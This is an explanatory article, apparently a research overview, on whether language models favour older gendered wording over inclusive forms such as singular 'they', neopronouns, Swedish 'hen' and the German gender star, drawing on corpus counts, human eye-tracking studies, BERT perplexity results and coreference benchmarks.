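# Gender bias and conservativity in language models: do models resist change toward inclusive forms?

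## What are gender-inclusive forms, and what would it mean for a model to resist them?

Gender-inclusive forms are words and spellings that cover people of any gender or avoid marking gender. English examples include "firefighter" in place of "fireman" and "they" for a single person. Swedish, French, German and many other languages have their own, some only a few decades old. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous collections of existing text, in which the older gendered forms are usually far more common. Brandl, Cui and Søgaard (2022), in *How Conservative are Language Models?*, asked whether models handle the newer pronouns as easily as people do, and they named the problem conservativity. Here the term means any tendency of a model to favour established usage over newer forms. Whether a model "resists" change is a question about patterns in the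 text it produces and in the probabilities behind that text, not about any wish to keep the language as it is.

### The forms

Singular "they" has two uses. In "Somebody left their umbrella", the speaker does not know the owner's gender or has no reason to mention it. English writers have used "they" this way since the fourteenth century, and grammarians have objected to it since the eighteenth. In "Jay is late, so I will call them", the word refers to a known person whose pronoun is "they", often because that person is non-binary, meaning neither simply a man nor simply a woman. This second use emerged only this century. *The American Psychological Association has endorsed the use of the singular "they"* (Out, 2019) reports that the association, whose manual many academic fields follow, advises "they" in both cases. Because the second use is so much newer, a model might handle "somebody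 … their" correctly but still make mistakes with "Jay … them".

A neopronoun is a recently coined pronoun that marks neither male nor female. The English set "xe, xem, xyr" works like "he, him, his", as in "Xe forgot xyr umbrella". German has "xier" and French has "iel". Tang et al. (2025) point out in *Do They Understand Them?* that neopronouns remain rare in models' training text. Swedish "hen" was just as rare at first. A linguist proposed it in 1966 alongside "han" (he) and "hon" (she), the press debated it in 2012, and the Swedish Academy added it to its dictionary in 2015. It refers to both unknown people and non-binary people. Brandl and colleagues reused a Swedish reading experiment on models, with sentences such as "Hen skulle få besök på kvällen" ("They would have visitors in the evening").

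Role nouns name a person's job or function. Many English role nouns come in sets of three, such as "firefighter", "fireman" and "firewoman", and the inclusive form is the neutral one. English speakers traditionally used "fireman" for everybody, which makes it a masculine generic. *Man Made Language Models?* (Doyen and Todirascu, 2025) defines a masculine generic as a masculine form that refers to a mixed group, or to a person whose gender is unknown, irrelevant or non-binary. In English, masculine generics are limited to some job titles and the old generic "he", but they occur throughout French because French nouns have grammatical gender. For example, "les étudiants" can mean a group of male students, but it is also the usual phrase for students of any gender.

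French writers who want to avoid this can name both groups, as in "les lectrices et les lecteurs" (the female and male readers), or choose a neutral noun, such as "le lectorat" (the readership). *Rédaction épicène, formulation neutre, rédaction non binaire et écriture inclusive*, from Quebec's language office, the OQLF, gives both examples. German writers can shorten the pair to "Bürger/-innen" (citizens), or put a star or a colon inside the word, as in "Kolleg\*innen" (colleagues) or "Schüler:innen" (pupils). The star and colon are meant to cover all gender identities, unlike the shortened pair, according to *Amtliches Regelwerk der deutschen Rechtschreibung* (2023), from the Rat für deutsche Rechtschreibung, the council that maintains the official spelling rules.

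### Two aims

Gender-inclusive forms serve two aims, including women and including non-binary people, which often but not always lead to the same wording. Feminist reformers have worked on role nouns for more than fifty years, and in English they recommend the neutral noun for everybody, so that jobs lose their association with men. Later reformers, concerned with trans and non-binary people, recommend neutral wording when someone's gender is unknown and otherwise the words that the person has chosen. Watson, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing values about gendered language reform in LLMs' revisions*, describe where these approaches differ. If a trans woman describes herself as a chairwoman, the feminist policy changes the word to "chairperson", while the later policy keeps "chairwoman" because a neutral word can be a way of not acknowledging her gender. They class this with misgendering,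 which ordinarily means referring to someone with words for a gender that is not theirs.

In French, the paired form "les lectrices et les lecteurs" explicitly includes women but leaves out readers who are neither women nor men. The OQLF therefore treats writing that balances women and men as a different style from non-binary writing. It advises against "iel" but recommends neutral nouns. A model that used many paired forms in French would do well at including women but badly at including non-binary people, and a single score for "inclusive language" would not show the difference.

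### How a model assigns probabilities

A language model is a program that predicts upcoming words by giving a probability to every possible next word. That is the definition of Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook. After "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", a good model gives "blue" or "clear" a fair probability and "refrigerator" almost none. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of these steps, which for four words gives:

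P(w₁ w₂ w₃ w₄) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁ w₂) × P(w₄ | w₁ w₂ w₃)

The vertical bar means "given". The simplest models estimate probabilities by counting. In 9,332 queries to a restaurant information system in Berkeley, California, Jurafsky and Martin found that "want" was followed by "chinese" with probability 0.0065 and by "english" with probability 0.0011. Both phrases are equally good English, and the sixfold difference comes from what people wanted to eat.

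Today's large models have billions of internal numbers instead of such a table of counts, and training adjusts these numbers in two stages. During pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text. Every adjustment raises the probability of the token that actually came next, so frequent wording ends up with high probability. During post-training, developers teach the model to follow instructions and meet their preferences, for instance by showing it good answers or having people rate its answers.

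Post-training can counteract patterns learned in pretraining. Watson and colleagues asked four post-trained models to revise 527 sentences from personal web pages, text that was probably in the models' pretraining data. The sentences contained more gendered than neutral role nouns, but the models replaced gendered nouns with neutral ones more often than the reverse.

Researchers usually report probabilities as surprisal, the negative logarithm:

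surprisal(w) = −log₂ P(w | the words before it)

The unit is the bit. A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with probability 1/8 has 3 bits. Perplexity is a score of how unexpected a whole text is to a model. Singh (2023), in *N-Grams and Language Models*, gives it as the Nth root of the inverse probability of the N words, which amounts to 2 raised to the average surprisal:

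perplexity = P(w₁ … w_N)^(−1/N) = 2^(average surprisal)

Take "Alex lost his keys", with invented probabilities and each word counted as one token.

| Word | Probability given the words before it | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Alex | 1/256 | 8 bits |
| lost | 1/64 | 6 bits |
| his | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| keys | 1/16 | 4 bits |

The total is 20 bits, the average is 5, and the perplexity is 2⁵ = 32. If "their", with a probability of 1/32 (5 bits), replaces "his" and the other words keep their probabilities, the total rises to 23 bits, the average to 5.75 and the perplexity to about 54. "Their" is eight times less likely than "his", but perplexity grows only by a factor of about 1.7 because the average spreads the change over four words. In a twelve-word sentence, the same swap would raise perplexity by a factor of about 1.2. Perplexity figures for pronouns therefore mean little without the sentence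 length, and fair comparisons use sentences that differ only in the pronoun.

### Five tests

"Does the model resist inclusive forms?" can mean at least five things, and researchers have measured all of them.

1. Does the model give the newer form a lower probability than the older one?
2. Does it write the newer form less often than people now do?
3. Does it fail to write the newer form when told to?
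4. Does it rate the newer form as less correct?
5. Does it remove the newer form when editing?

A "yes" is a sign of conservativity, and a model fails a test when the answer is yes.

For test 1, researchers compare surprisal or perplexity, or calculate the newer form's share of the total probability of the available options. Watson, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Do language models practice what they preach?*, divide the probability of the neutral form by the total probability of all the forms that could fill the slot. If "her" has a probability of 1/8 in the sentence about Alex, the share of "their" is (1/32) ÷ (1/4 + 1/8 + 1/32), or 1/13, about 8%. The method requires access to a model's probabilities. OpenAI withdrew that access for the older GPT models in the study, so this kind of evidence tends to come from models that anyone can download.

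Test 2 requires human-written text for comparison. Doyen and Todirascu, for example, measured the proportions of masculine generics, inclusive forms and neutral nouns among all nouns referring to people, in answers written by models and by humans.

Test 3 covers direct instructions ("use gender-neutral language") and pronouns that a text has already supplied. The ability to keep using the supplied pronoun is called pronoun fidelity. Models that fail at this tend to switch to "he" or "she". In the tests reported in *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025), most models that dropped a neopronoun replaced it with one of these, and fewer used "they".

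Test 4 can give a different answer from test 1, though the two seem similar. To say whether a sentence is grammatical, a model must have learned what "grammatical" means as well as the grammar itself. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) argues that such questions therefore underestimate what models have learned. Probability isn't a direct measure of grammaticality either. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, on the internal states of language models. The probes distinguished grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones better than the models' own probabilities did, and the two sets of scores were only moderately correlated.

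Test 5 covers everyday tasks such as proofreading, paraphrasing and summarising. *ProText* (2026) is a benchmark for misgendering in such tasks. In one response Watson and colleagues collected, a model removed "outdoorsperson" on the grounds that another wording sounded more "natural".

This table shows how the results can differ for an imaginary model on a single sentence, "Alex lost their keys".

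| Test | What the researcher does | What the model does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compares "his" and "their" after "Alex lost" | Gives "his" eight times the probability | Fails |
| 2 | Collects many such sentences from the model and from people | Writes "their" in 8% of them, as people do | Passes |
| 3 | Adds that Alex uses they/them pronouns | Writes "their" | Passes |
| 4 | Asks which pronoun is most correct | Answers "his" | Fails |
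| 5 | Asks for a proofread | Leaves "their" alone | Passes |

Real models show similar splits. Watson and colleagues gave nine models sentences such as "Hayden left ___ computer on". When the prompt asked for "correct" or "natural" language, singular "they" had a very low share. A note that Hayden uses they/them pronouns raised that share in all nine models, though by very different amounts. A researcher who ran only one of these prompts would have concluded either that the models resist singular "they" or that they use it fairly readily.

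### Rarity and resistance

Test 1 is the easiest to run, but also the easiest to misread. To predict language accurately, a model must give rare forms a low probability. Hu and colleagues point out that a good model should give "He went to the store" a higher probability than "Cordelia went to the store" because few people are called Cordelia, even though both sentences are grammatical.

They also give a formula for it. The probability of a sentence s depends on the message m that somebody wants to express and on whether the sentence follows the grammar (g = 1) or contains an error (g = 0):

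P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m), summed over all m and both values of g

In this scheme a "message" includes the choice between alternative wordings, so "Alex lost his keys" and "Alex lost their keys" count as two messages. Each is the only correct way to express its message, so P(s | m, g = 1) is 1 for both. If errors are rare and about equally likely in the two cases, the grammar terms nearly cancel when one sentence's probability is divided by the other's. This leaves roughly the ratio of the two values of P(m), which reflects how often people choose each wording. A model can therefore give "his" and "their" very different probabilities while treating both as correct. Frequency can even outweigh grammar. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gave the correct "The moons emerge" a higher surprisal than the incorrect "The moon emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons.

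To find resistance, a researcher has to compare the model's share with the share in human writing. Suppose the model gives "their" a share of 1/13. If people also write "their" in one out of thirteen such sentences, the model matches usage. If people now write it in four out of thirteen, the model underestimates the form by a factor of four, or 2 bits. Only test 2 can distinguish these cases, because test 1 gives the same result in both.

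The comparison also depends on whose writing the model is compared with, and from what period. Training text goes back decades, so a model can match it perfectly and still lag behind current writers. Usage also varies by setting. In *Geschlechtergerechte Schreibung* (2023), the German spelling council noted that universities increasingly use the gender star and similar signs, systematically departing from the official rules that bind schools and public offices. A model's writing could therefore be current for some readers but outdated for others.

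In test 3, a form's rarity is a much weaker reason for a model not to use it, because the text has already stated that Alex uses they/them. The relevant frequency is how often people write "their" after such a statement, and a form that is rare overall can be the expected one there. A model that still writes "his" has given the statement too little weight, or has never learned the form well enough to produce it.

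Tests 4 and 5 raise a separate difficulty because official norms sometimes exclude the newer form. In 2023 the council decided not to recommend the star for the official rules and described usage as still in flux. A model that answers "no" when asked whether "Kolleg\*innen" follows official German spelling is therefore accurate. The same answer would be conservative if the user had asked only whether German speakers write the word that way.

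## How widely do people use inclusive forms, and how easily do they read them?

Counts of published text show how often writers choose inclusive forms, and provide the human data for test 2. Reading experiments show how much a form slows people down. Reading time is the nearest human equivalent to surprisal because readers tend to spend longer on words they did not expect.

### How often writers use them

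In 2012 Swedish print media used "hen" once for every 13,000 uses of "han" or "hon", and a year later once for every 416, according to The Local, a news site. Another account of the same counts dates both figures a year earlier, which fits the start of the public debate better. By 2018 the ratio was one to 133, an almost hundredfold increase, but "hen" was still less than 1% of these pronouns. A model that matched the 2018 press would give "hen" a surprisal of about 7 bits where one of the three pronouns has to come next. This is an average over all sentences, and in most of them the writer presumably knew that the person was a woman or a man. In a sentence about someone whose gender is unknown, the model should probably give "hen" a much higher probability.

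Singular "they" is harder to count because it looks the same as plural "they", so somebody has to read each sentence to tell them apart. Acceptability judgements can partly substitute for counts. According to *Processing singular "they" is harder than plural "they"*, "they" has become the dominant pronoun for non-binary people, but only some English speakers accept a sentence such as "Sarah slept because they were tired".

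The most detailed counts are for German. Ochs and Rüdiger (2025), in *Of stars and colons*, counted every form of 131 common nouns that refer to people. They searched about 1.2 billion words and punctuation marks published between 2015 and 2023 by 15 newspapers, magazines and other press sources in Germany, Austria and Switzerland.

| Form | Example ("author") | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine | Autor, Autoren | 84.85% |
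| Feminine | Autorin, Autorinnen | 13.83% |
| With star, colon or underscore | Autor\*in, Autor:innen | 0.69% |
| With slash, brackets or capital I | Autor/-in, AutorInnen | 0.63% |

The last two rows total 1.3%, but German journalists write inclusively more often than that. The search counted the full pair "Autorinnen und Autoren" as one feminine and one masculine form, and it left out neutral nouns such as "Lehrkräfte" (teaching staff). The masculine row also combines masculine generics with references to particular men, and no program can yet separate the two reliably.

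Use of the newer spellings rose quickly from a low base. From 2019, when German law added a third gender category, the star was about twelve times as frequent as before, although growth slowed in 2023. The left-wing daily *taz* printed 94% of all the forms with a star, colon or underscore. When Ochs and Rüdiger removed *taz* from the data, the increase in the other 14 sources was still statistically significant, but from a far lower level.

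Usage also varies by noun. In 2023 almost 14% of the forms of "Erzieher" (preschool teacher) had a star, colon or underscore. For "Präsident" (president), all the inclusive spellings together made up 0.01% over the whole period. Ochs and Rüdiger suggest that writers use the new spellings mainly for unspecified groups, such as tenants or pupils, and seldom need them for nouns that usually refer to a known individual. A single editorial decision can also change the counts. The news agency dpa promised in 2021 to avoid masculine generics, and in the next two years it printed "Autor/in" or "Autor/innen" 25,680 times. The result of testing a model on one noun, or comparing it with one newspaper, could therefore depend heavily on which noun or newspaper the researcher chose.

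### How much of a text is affected

Low counts of inclusive forms can mean that writers avoid them, or that most sentences have no place for one. Müller-Spitzer, Ochs and colleagues (2024) examined the second possibility in *Less than one percent of words would be affected by gender-inclusive language*. Two research assistants read 261 German press texts from 2006 to 2020 and marked every word that an inclusive rewrite would have to change. Of these texts, 184 were dpa reports from before the agency's promise, and the rest were magazine articles.

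On average, 0.95% of the words would change (0.73% in the agency reports and 1.18% in the magazines). More than a third of the texts would not change at all. The estimate covers only the 8,840 words that both assistants classified the same way, out of 11,375 that at least one of them had marked as referring to people. If the disputed words needed changing at the same rate, the total would be about 1.2%, so the disagreement barely affects the conclusion.

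Müller-Spitzer and colleagues tested the complaint that inclusive language makes German texts long and hard to read. They found that one word in a hundred would change, which is good evidence against the complaint. For judging a model, it is more useful to know that about 25% of the nouns referring to people would change, all of them masculine generics, because these are the nouns where a writer or a model has a choice. Since they make up so few of the words, perplexity over whole articles would barely reflect how a model handles them.

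The hand-marked texts also give a rough idea of what the masculine row in the table contains. Masculine generics made up 25% of the nouns for people, and masculine nouns for particular men made up 23%. But the balance varied a lot by publication, with nouns for particular men making up 36% of the total in the agency reports and 9% in the magazines.

### Reading "hen"

Opponents of "hen" have argued that it is distracting and hard to understand. Vergoossen, Pärnamets and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Are New Gender-Neutral Pronouns Difficult to Process in Reading?*, using eye-tracking to record where readers' eyes rested and for how long. They analysed data from 120 students, each of whom read 48 pairs of sentences. The first sentence in each pair introduced a person and the second began with a pronoun, as in "The carpenter signed the contract. Hen looked forward to starting the new job."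 Half the nouns were neutral, such as "person" or "architect", and half suggested a gender by definition ("sister") or by stereotype ("carpenter"). The pronoun was either "hen" or a suitable "han" or "hon".

The researchers found that "hen" made no difference to readers' first look at the pronoun or to any return to the noun, but readers spent 43 milliseconds longer on the three words after it. That delay was 0.86% of the roughly five seconds it took to read the whole sentence pair. It was about 6% of the time spent on those three words, which is small but not trivial. Students answered 93% of the comprehension questions correctly, and the pronoun had no effect on their answers.

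The evidence that "hen" delays reading of the three words after it is fairly strong. The researchers used Bayes factors, which measure how many times more likely the data are if an effect exists than if it does not. The factor for those words was 10, the threshold they had set in advance for strong evidence. For the pronoun itself it was 0.12, so the data were about eight times more likely if "hen" caused no delay there.

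Vergoossen and colleagues concluded from their experiment that "hen" might be somewhat harder to process, but that the effect is small and leaves comprehension intact. Brandl and colleagues, who compared language models with this experiment, made the stronger claim that it "found no evidence" that Swedish speakers find neutral pronouns harder to process. A model that assigns "hen" a slightly lower probability than "han" therefore behaves much like these readers, and only a large difference would set it apart from them. It is hard to say how large, because no fixed rate converts milliseconds of reading time into bits of surprisal.

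The cause of the delay is unclear. If it came from a clash between "hen" and the gender a noun suggested, it should have been smallest after neutral nouns. But it was larger there, with students spending 720 milliseconds on the following words after a neutral noun and 680 after a gendered one. Novelty does not explain the delay well either, because it was the same for students who often came across "hen" as for those who rarely did, and it did not clearly shrink during the experiment.

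The sample also limits how widely the result applies. According to *Open data*, the published dataset, the sessions ran from September 2017 to March 2018. All the students already knew "hen" and rated it 3.3 out of 4 on average. Older readers, or readers who dislike the word, might slow down more.

People can judge a sentence more harshly than their reading times suggest. Renström, Lindqvist and Gustafsson Sendén asked Swedes to rate sentences such as "Anna took a nap, hen was tired". Respondents found "hen" for a specific person less grammatical than "she", but not really difficult to read. Tests 1 and 4 can thus give different results for people as well as for models.

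### Reading singular "they" and Spanish "-x"

"They" is an old word with a newer use, so any difficulty in reading it should come from its grammatical number rather than its novelty. In *"They" as a gender-unspecified singular pronoun*, Sanford and Filik (2007) tracked the eye movements of 36 native English speakers as they read 24 short texts, each in one of four versions. In one text, Mr Jones sees either "someone" or "some people" across the road and asks either "them" or "her" where the station is.

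Readers spent a total of 390 milliseconds on "asked them" when "them" meant one person, and 331 when it meant several. The difference appeared only in total reading time, which includes rereading, and not in the early measures. A true mismatch, "some people … her", took 431 milliseconds and disrupted reading earlier. Sanford and Filik concluded that readers who see "them" first look for a plural, then quickly accept a single person.

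This result shows that singular "they" is harder to process than plural "they", although it is often described as a difficulty with singular "they" itself. A writer who mentions "someone" has to choose between "them" and "him" or "her". Readers took 340 milliseconds over "him" or "her" after "someone", 50 less than over "them", but the difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for "them" being a letter longer. This second contrast is the relevant one for comparing a model's probabilities for "his" and "their", and it gives no clear advantage to the older pronouns.

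The findings above apply to "someone". In *How gender-expectancy affects the processing of "them"*, people rated "them" as less natural the more strongly the noun suggested a gender, from "cyclist" to "mechanic" to "spokeswoman". Results for "somebody … their" are therefore not a suitable human baseline for "Sarah … their".

Spanish "-x" is more unusual than either pronoun because it replaces a grammatical ending and has no settled pronunciation. "Todos" means "all" for men or for a mixed group, "todas" means "all" for women, and "todxs" covers everybody. In *Processing of Pronouns With Gender-Inclusive –x in Spanish*, Román Irizarry and Guzzardo Tamargo (2025) gave 51 students in Puerto Rico sentences such as "Ochenta estudiantes asistieron a la asamblea; no todxs votaron a favor" ("Eighty students attended the assembly; not all voted in favour").

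Students took longer to read "todxs" than "todos" on every measure, from the first glance to the total time. They also looked at "todxs" for longer than "todas" before first moving on (368 milliseconds against 319), but spent less time on "todxs" in total (674 against 742). The feminine is familiar, so novelty cannot explain why it was slowest overall. The more likely reason is that "todas" means that all eighty students in the sentence were women, which nothing else in it had suggested. The ending did not affect how accurately participants answered questions.

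Román Irizarry and Guzzardo Tamargo attribute the early difficulty to surprisal: readers form expectations from the language they have seen, and few have seen "todxs" often. They also warn that their sample was probably too small. The students knew the study was about inclusive language, and most approved of it. Earlier Spanish experiments, which timed whole sentences rather than single words, gave conflicting results. Zarwanitzer (2019) found that nouns with "-x" or "-e" slowed readers, whereas Stetie and Zunino (2022) found no difference in reading time.

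| Inclusive form | Compared with | Difference in reading time |
|---|---|---|
| "hen" | "han" or "hon" | 43 ms longer, on the next three words only |
| "them" for one person | "them" for several people | 59 ms longer in total |
| "them" for one person | "him" or "her" for one person | None after allowing for word length |
| "-x" pronouns | "-o" pronouns | 132 ms longer in total |
| "-x" pronouns | "-a" pronouns | 68 ms shorter in total |

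The experiments timed different stretches of text, so the reading times are not comparable across languages. The table does show how much the results depend on which older form researchers pick for comparison.

### Whom readers imagine

People can read a form quickly and still be misled by it. Gygax and colleagues (2008) gave people a sentence with a plural role noun, followed by a sentence that mentioned women or men in the group, and asked whether the second was a sensible continuation. In French and German, where the role nouns were masculine generics, people accepted continuations about men more readily, even for jobs associated with women. In English, answers followed the job's stereotype. Müller-Spitzer and colleagues cite this study along with several later German ones that also found a male bias.

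In the Spanish study by Stetie and Zunino, readers were asked whom a sentence was about. After masculine "-o" nouns, they also chose a group of men more often than a mixed group, while "-x" and "-e" made them think of mixed groups. They took longer to answer after "-o", so working out who is meant may use some of the effort that the masculine saves in reading. The bias toward men was weaker for jobs less stereotypically male than "carpinteros" (carpenters). Müller-Spitzer and colleagues likewise note that stereotypes and the real proportion of women in a group alter the effect. Some German linguists reject the conclusion that the masculine favours men and hold that it is neutral by default. They argue mainly from grammatical theory and the history of the language, which do not explain why readers in these experiments thought of men more often.

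Not all inclusive forms remove the bias. In a recruitment task in English and Swedish, Lindqvist and colleagues (2019) found that "he/she", "ze" and "hen" eliminated it, but singular "they" did not. The form that English readers find easiest to read may therefore do less to change whom they picture.

### Differences between readers

*A Bayesian account of pronoun and neopronoun acquisition* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2025) proposes a mathematical model of why some people pick up a new pronoun faster than others. In the model, each speaker has a general expectation about pronouns, called a prior, and a separate one for each person they talk about. Both change as the speaker hears pronouns in use. Speakers also take on their community's expectations, so someone with many non-binary friends starts out more open to unfamiliar pronouns.

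A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that two people both expect "xe" for a new acquaintance with a probability of 1%. The first holds this expectation as firmly as if it came from 100 earlier observations, one of them "xe". The second holds it as loosely as if it came from 10 observations, with "xe" counting for 0.1. Both then hear five people call the acquaintance "xe":

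first person: (1 + 5) / (100 + 5) ≈ 6%

second person: (0.1 + 5) / (10 + 5) = 34%

The same evidence leaves speakers with rigid and flexible priors far apart. Jacobs and Grobol point out that someone who rejects the pronoun can have a rigid prior, but so can someone who is willing to use it and has not heard it enough. They have not yet tested this account on data. The Swedish experiment does not support it, because experience with "hen" made no difference there. However, that experiment measured reading, and the account is mainly about which pronoun a speaker produces.

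Groups of readers also prefer different forms. In Sweden, younger people, women, people on the left and people interested in gender issues like the gender-neutral pronoun "hen" more than others do, according to Renström and colleagues. In German surveys that Ochs and Rüdiger cite, queer respondents rated masculine generics above paired forms such as "Lehrerinnen und Lehrer", which mention only women and men.

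The human benchmark is therefore a set of figures, each specific to one form, one kind of sentence and one group of people. Almost all the reading figures come from students, many of them sympathetic to the new forms, so they probably show how easily people who are used to the idea can read inclusive language. A model that has more trouble than these students does not necessarily have more trouble than the average reader.

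## Do models find gender-neutral pronouns harder to process than "he" and "she"?

Models have no reading times to measure, so researchers measure difficulty in two other ways: how unexpected a text becomes when it contains the pronoun, and how often a program mistakes whom the pronoun refers to. Brandl and colleagues measured the first in English, Danish and Swedish, and the second in English and Danish. They concluded that gender-neutral pronouns are difficult for models but not for people, and that this could limit the pronouns' spread. The differences they measured are real but don't fully support that conclusion, because much of the gap is what we would expect from the pronouns' rarity, and the worst score came from a program that was not a language model.

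### The sentences and the score

Brandl and colleagues took 384 sentence pairs from the Swedish eye-tracking experiment on "hen". They translated the pairs into English and Danish with Google Translate and corrected the output by hand to match the Swedish meaning. In English they compared "he" and "she" with "they" and "xe". In Danish they compared "han" and "hun" with "de", a plural pronoun that also serves as a gender-neutral singular, and with the neopronoun "høn".

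They ran each language through its own version of BERT, a model that Google introduced in 2018 and that is tiny by current standards. Chatbots predict the next token from the tokens before it, whereas BERT fills in a hidden word using the words on both sides. The usual perplexity formula therefore does not fit, and Brandl and colleagues used one from Wang, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Does It Make Sense?*:

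score = (P(w₁ | all other words) × … × P(wₙ | all other words))^(−1/n)

BERT hides each of the n words in turn and gives a probability for the hidden word. As with ordinary perplexity, a higher score means a less expected text. Wang and colleagues used the score to pick the sensible sentence from pairs, such as one sentence about putting a turkey into a fridge and another about putting an elephant into one. With BERT, the score identified the sensible sentence 70.1% of the time, compared with 99.1% for people, so the score is a rather noisy guide to what makes sense.

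Perplexities are not comparable between languages, so Brandl and colleagues set the perplexity for the gendered pronouns to 1 in each language. The first column of numbers below gives their results. The other two convert each ratio into bits for a hypothetical 11-word text.

| Pronoun | Relative perplexity | Extra bits per word | Extra bits over 11 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish "de" | 1.21 | 0.28 | 3.0 |
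| English "they" | 1.49 | 0.58 | 6.3 |
| Swedish "hen" | 1.80 | 0.85 | 9.3 |
| English "xe" | 2.37 | 1.24 | 13.7 |
| Danish "høn" | 3.35 | 1.74 | 19.2 |

All the differences between pronouns within a language were statistically significant.

It is easy to misread the 1.8 for "hen" as meaning that "hen" is not quite twice as unexpected as "han" or "hon". The score is an average per word, so one has to raise the ratio to the power n to recover the difference for the whole text. The Swedish pair about a 70-year-old who vacuums the living room and then has visitors contains 11 words. If each word is one token and punctuation is ignored, a ratio of 1.8 gives:

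1.8¹¹ ≈ 640

11 × log₂ 1.8 ≈ 9.3 bits

With "hen", the product of the word probabilities is about 640 times smaller.

The pronoun may not account for all of this. BERT uses the pronoun to predict every other word, so replacing "han" with "hen" changes their probabilities too. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) examined pairs of sentences that differ in one key word and found that this word explained at most about half of the difference in perplexity. If the same held for the Swedish sentences, "hen" itself would account for no more than about 4.7 bits, which would make it up to 25 times less likely than the gendered pronoun.

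### Inside the model

Brandl and colleagues also looked at how BERT connects the pronoun to the noun. BERT processes a text in 12 layers and represents each token as a list of numbers. Each layer updates each token's list with information from the other tokens, and numbers called attention weights control how much comes from each. Information can reach the pronoun directly from the noun or through other words, so the weights in one layer show only part of the connection.

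Attention flow adds up all the routes between the noun and the pronoun. It treats the model as a network of pipes, with each attention weight as the capacity of a pipe between one layer and the next. The flow is the largest amount that could pass from one word to the other through the whole network. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one route has pipes of capacity 0.5 and 0.3, and a separate route has pipes of 0.1 and 0.2. The narrowest pipe limits each route, so the total flow is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4.

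The researchers then checked whether sentence pairs with higher perplexity also had more flow between noun and pronoun. In the first layer of the Swedish model, the two were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.09 for "hen" and 0.19 for the gendered pronouns. By the sixth layer, the correlations had risen to 0.72 and 0.65. In English they ended at 0.49 for "xe", 0.33 for "they" and 0.28 for "he" and "she", and in Danish they stayed below 0.25.

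Brandl and colleagues took this pattern, together with the higher perplexity, as a sign that models struggle with gender-neutral pronouns. The attention results add little support for this, because in Swedish the correlation is nearly as strong for "han" and "hon" as for "hen". The paper's abstract also describes attention as "more dispersed" for the neutral pronouns, but a correlation between attention flow and perplexity does not measure how widely attention is spread.

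Another of their analyses suggests that the Swedish model had learned something about "hen". They compared the lists of numbers that represent the Swedish pronouns in the model, along with the unrelated word "bok" (book), using cosine similarity, which is high when two lists point in nearly the same direction. In the first layer, "hen" and "bok" were both unlike "han" and "hon", but in the sixth and twelfth layers "hen" was similar to them. The model therefore represented "hen" much like the other third-person pronouns, even though it gave the word a low probability.

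### Working out whom the pronoun means

A model could assign "they" a low probability and still interpret it correctly. Brandl and colleagues tested interpretation with coreference resolution, the task of deciding which person or thing a word refers to. They used Winogender, a set of English sentences that mention two people and then a pronoun that sensibly fits only one of them, as in "The cashier told the customer that their card was declined." With 240 sentences for each pronoun, the program they tested found the right person in 43.75% of the sentences with "he", 42.92% with "she", 27.92% with "they" and 0% with "xe". Guessing between the two people would be right half the time, so the program was weak even with "he", partly because such programs can also leave a pronoun unlinked.

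The zero for "xe", the most striking number in the study, came from Hugging Face's program NeuralCoref, not from BERT. According to the slide presentation *France is AI*, hand-written rules first pick out the words that might refer to something, and the program then compares these candidates in pairs, using about twenty features such as the distance between them. If the rules miss a pronoun, the program never compares it with other words. This probably happened to "xe", which the program usually failed to link to anything.

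Earlier research had found this weakness. In *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*, Cao and Daumé III (2019) collected 95 documents, including Wikipedia articles about non-binary people, articles from LGBTQ periodicals and fan fiction. "They" and neopronouns made up 53% of the pronouns. Each of the five coreference systems they tested detected at least 95% of the "he" and "she" pronouns. On average, the systems detected about 90% of "they" but only 13% of neopronouns, and two detected no neopronouns. The highest F1 score was 34%. F1 combines the share of a system's links that are correct with the share of correct links that it finds. One system that scored 34% had reached 60% on a standard test.

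In each Winogender sentence, the pronoun could refer to either of two individuals, so the test cannot show whether a system reads "they" as plural. Baumler and Rudinger (2022), in *Recognition of They/Them as Singular Personal Pronouns in Coreference Resolution*, wrote 4,077 sentence templates in which "they" could refer to either a group or a named person, such as "The paramedics tried to help Riley even though they were already dead." The five systems they tested, two of them built on BERT, chose correctly in 85% to 99% of the sentences where "they" meant the group, but in only 0.8% to 14.5% of those where it meant the named person. A fluent English speaker who checked 100 of the templates resolved 96% of them.

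The systems did better when "someone" replaced the name, averaging 31%, and the best reached 62%. People also tend to accept "someone … they" more readily than "Riley … they", but the systems had far more trouble than people with both.

Baumler and Rudinger traced the problem to OntoNotes, the collection of news and other texts used to train all five systems on the task. They read 100 of its sentences containing "they" or "them" and found none in which the word clearly referred to one person. The plain BERT system did best with named individuals, perhaps because BERT's pretraining text included Wikipedia, which has allowed singular "they" since at least 2017. But it also had the lowest score on plural "they", and its rate of choosing neither candidate was more than twice the average. Some of its advantage might therefore come from a weaker preference for the group rather than from better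 handling of singular "they".

Newer systems let researchers compare specialised programs with general language models. *WinoPron* (Gautam, Steuer and colleagues, 2024) rebuilt Winogender to fix faults that could distort its results. For example, 17% of the original templates needed a different verb for "they" ("he was" but "they were"), and only 4 of the 120 used an object form such as "him" or "them". The new version has 360 templates, evenly divided between subject, object and possessive forms, and each works with all four pronouns. The table gives F1 scores for three of the nine systems tested.

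| System | he | she | they | xe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingMess, a specialised resolver | 79.2 | 76.3 | 67.5 | 8.5 |
| SpanBERT-large, a BERT-type model trained further for the task | 71.5 | 71.6 | 68.9 | 68.5 |
| FLAN-T5-xl, a general model trained to follow instructions | 88.8 | 90.6 | 88.6 | 88.0 |

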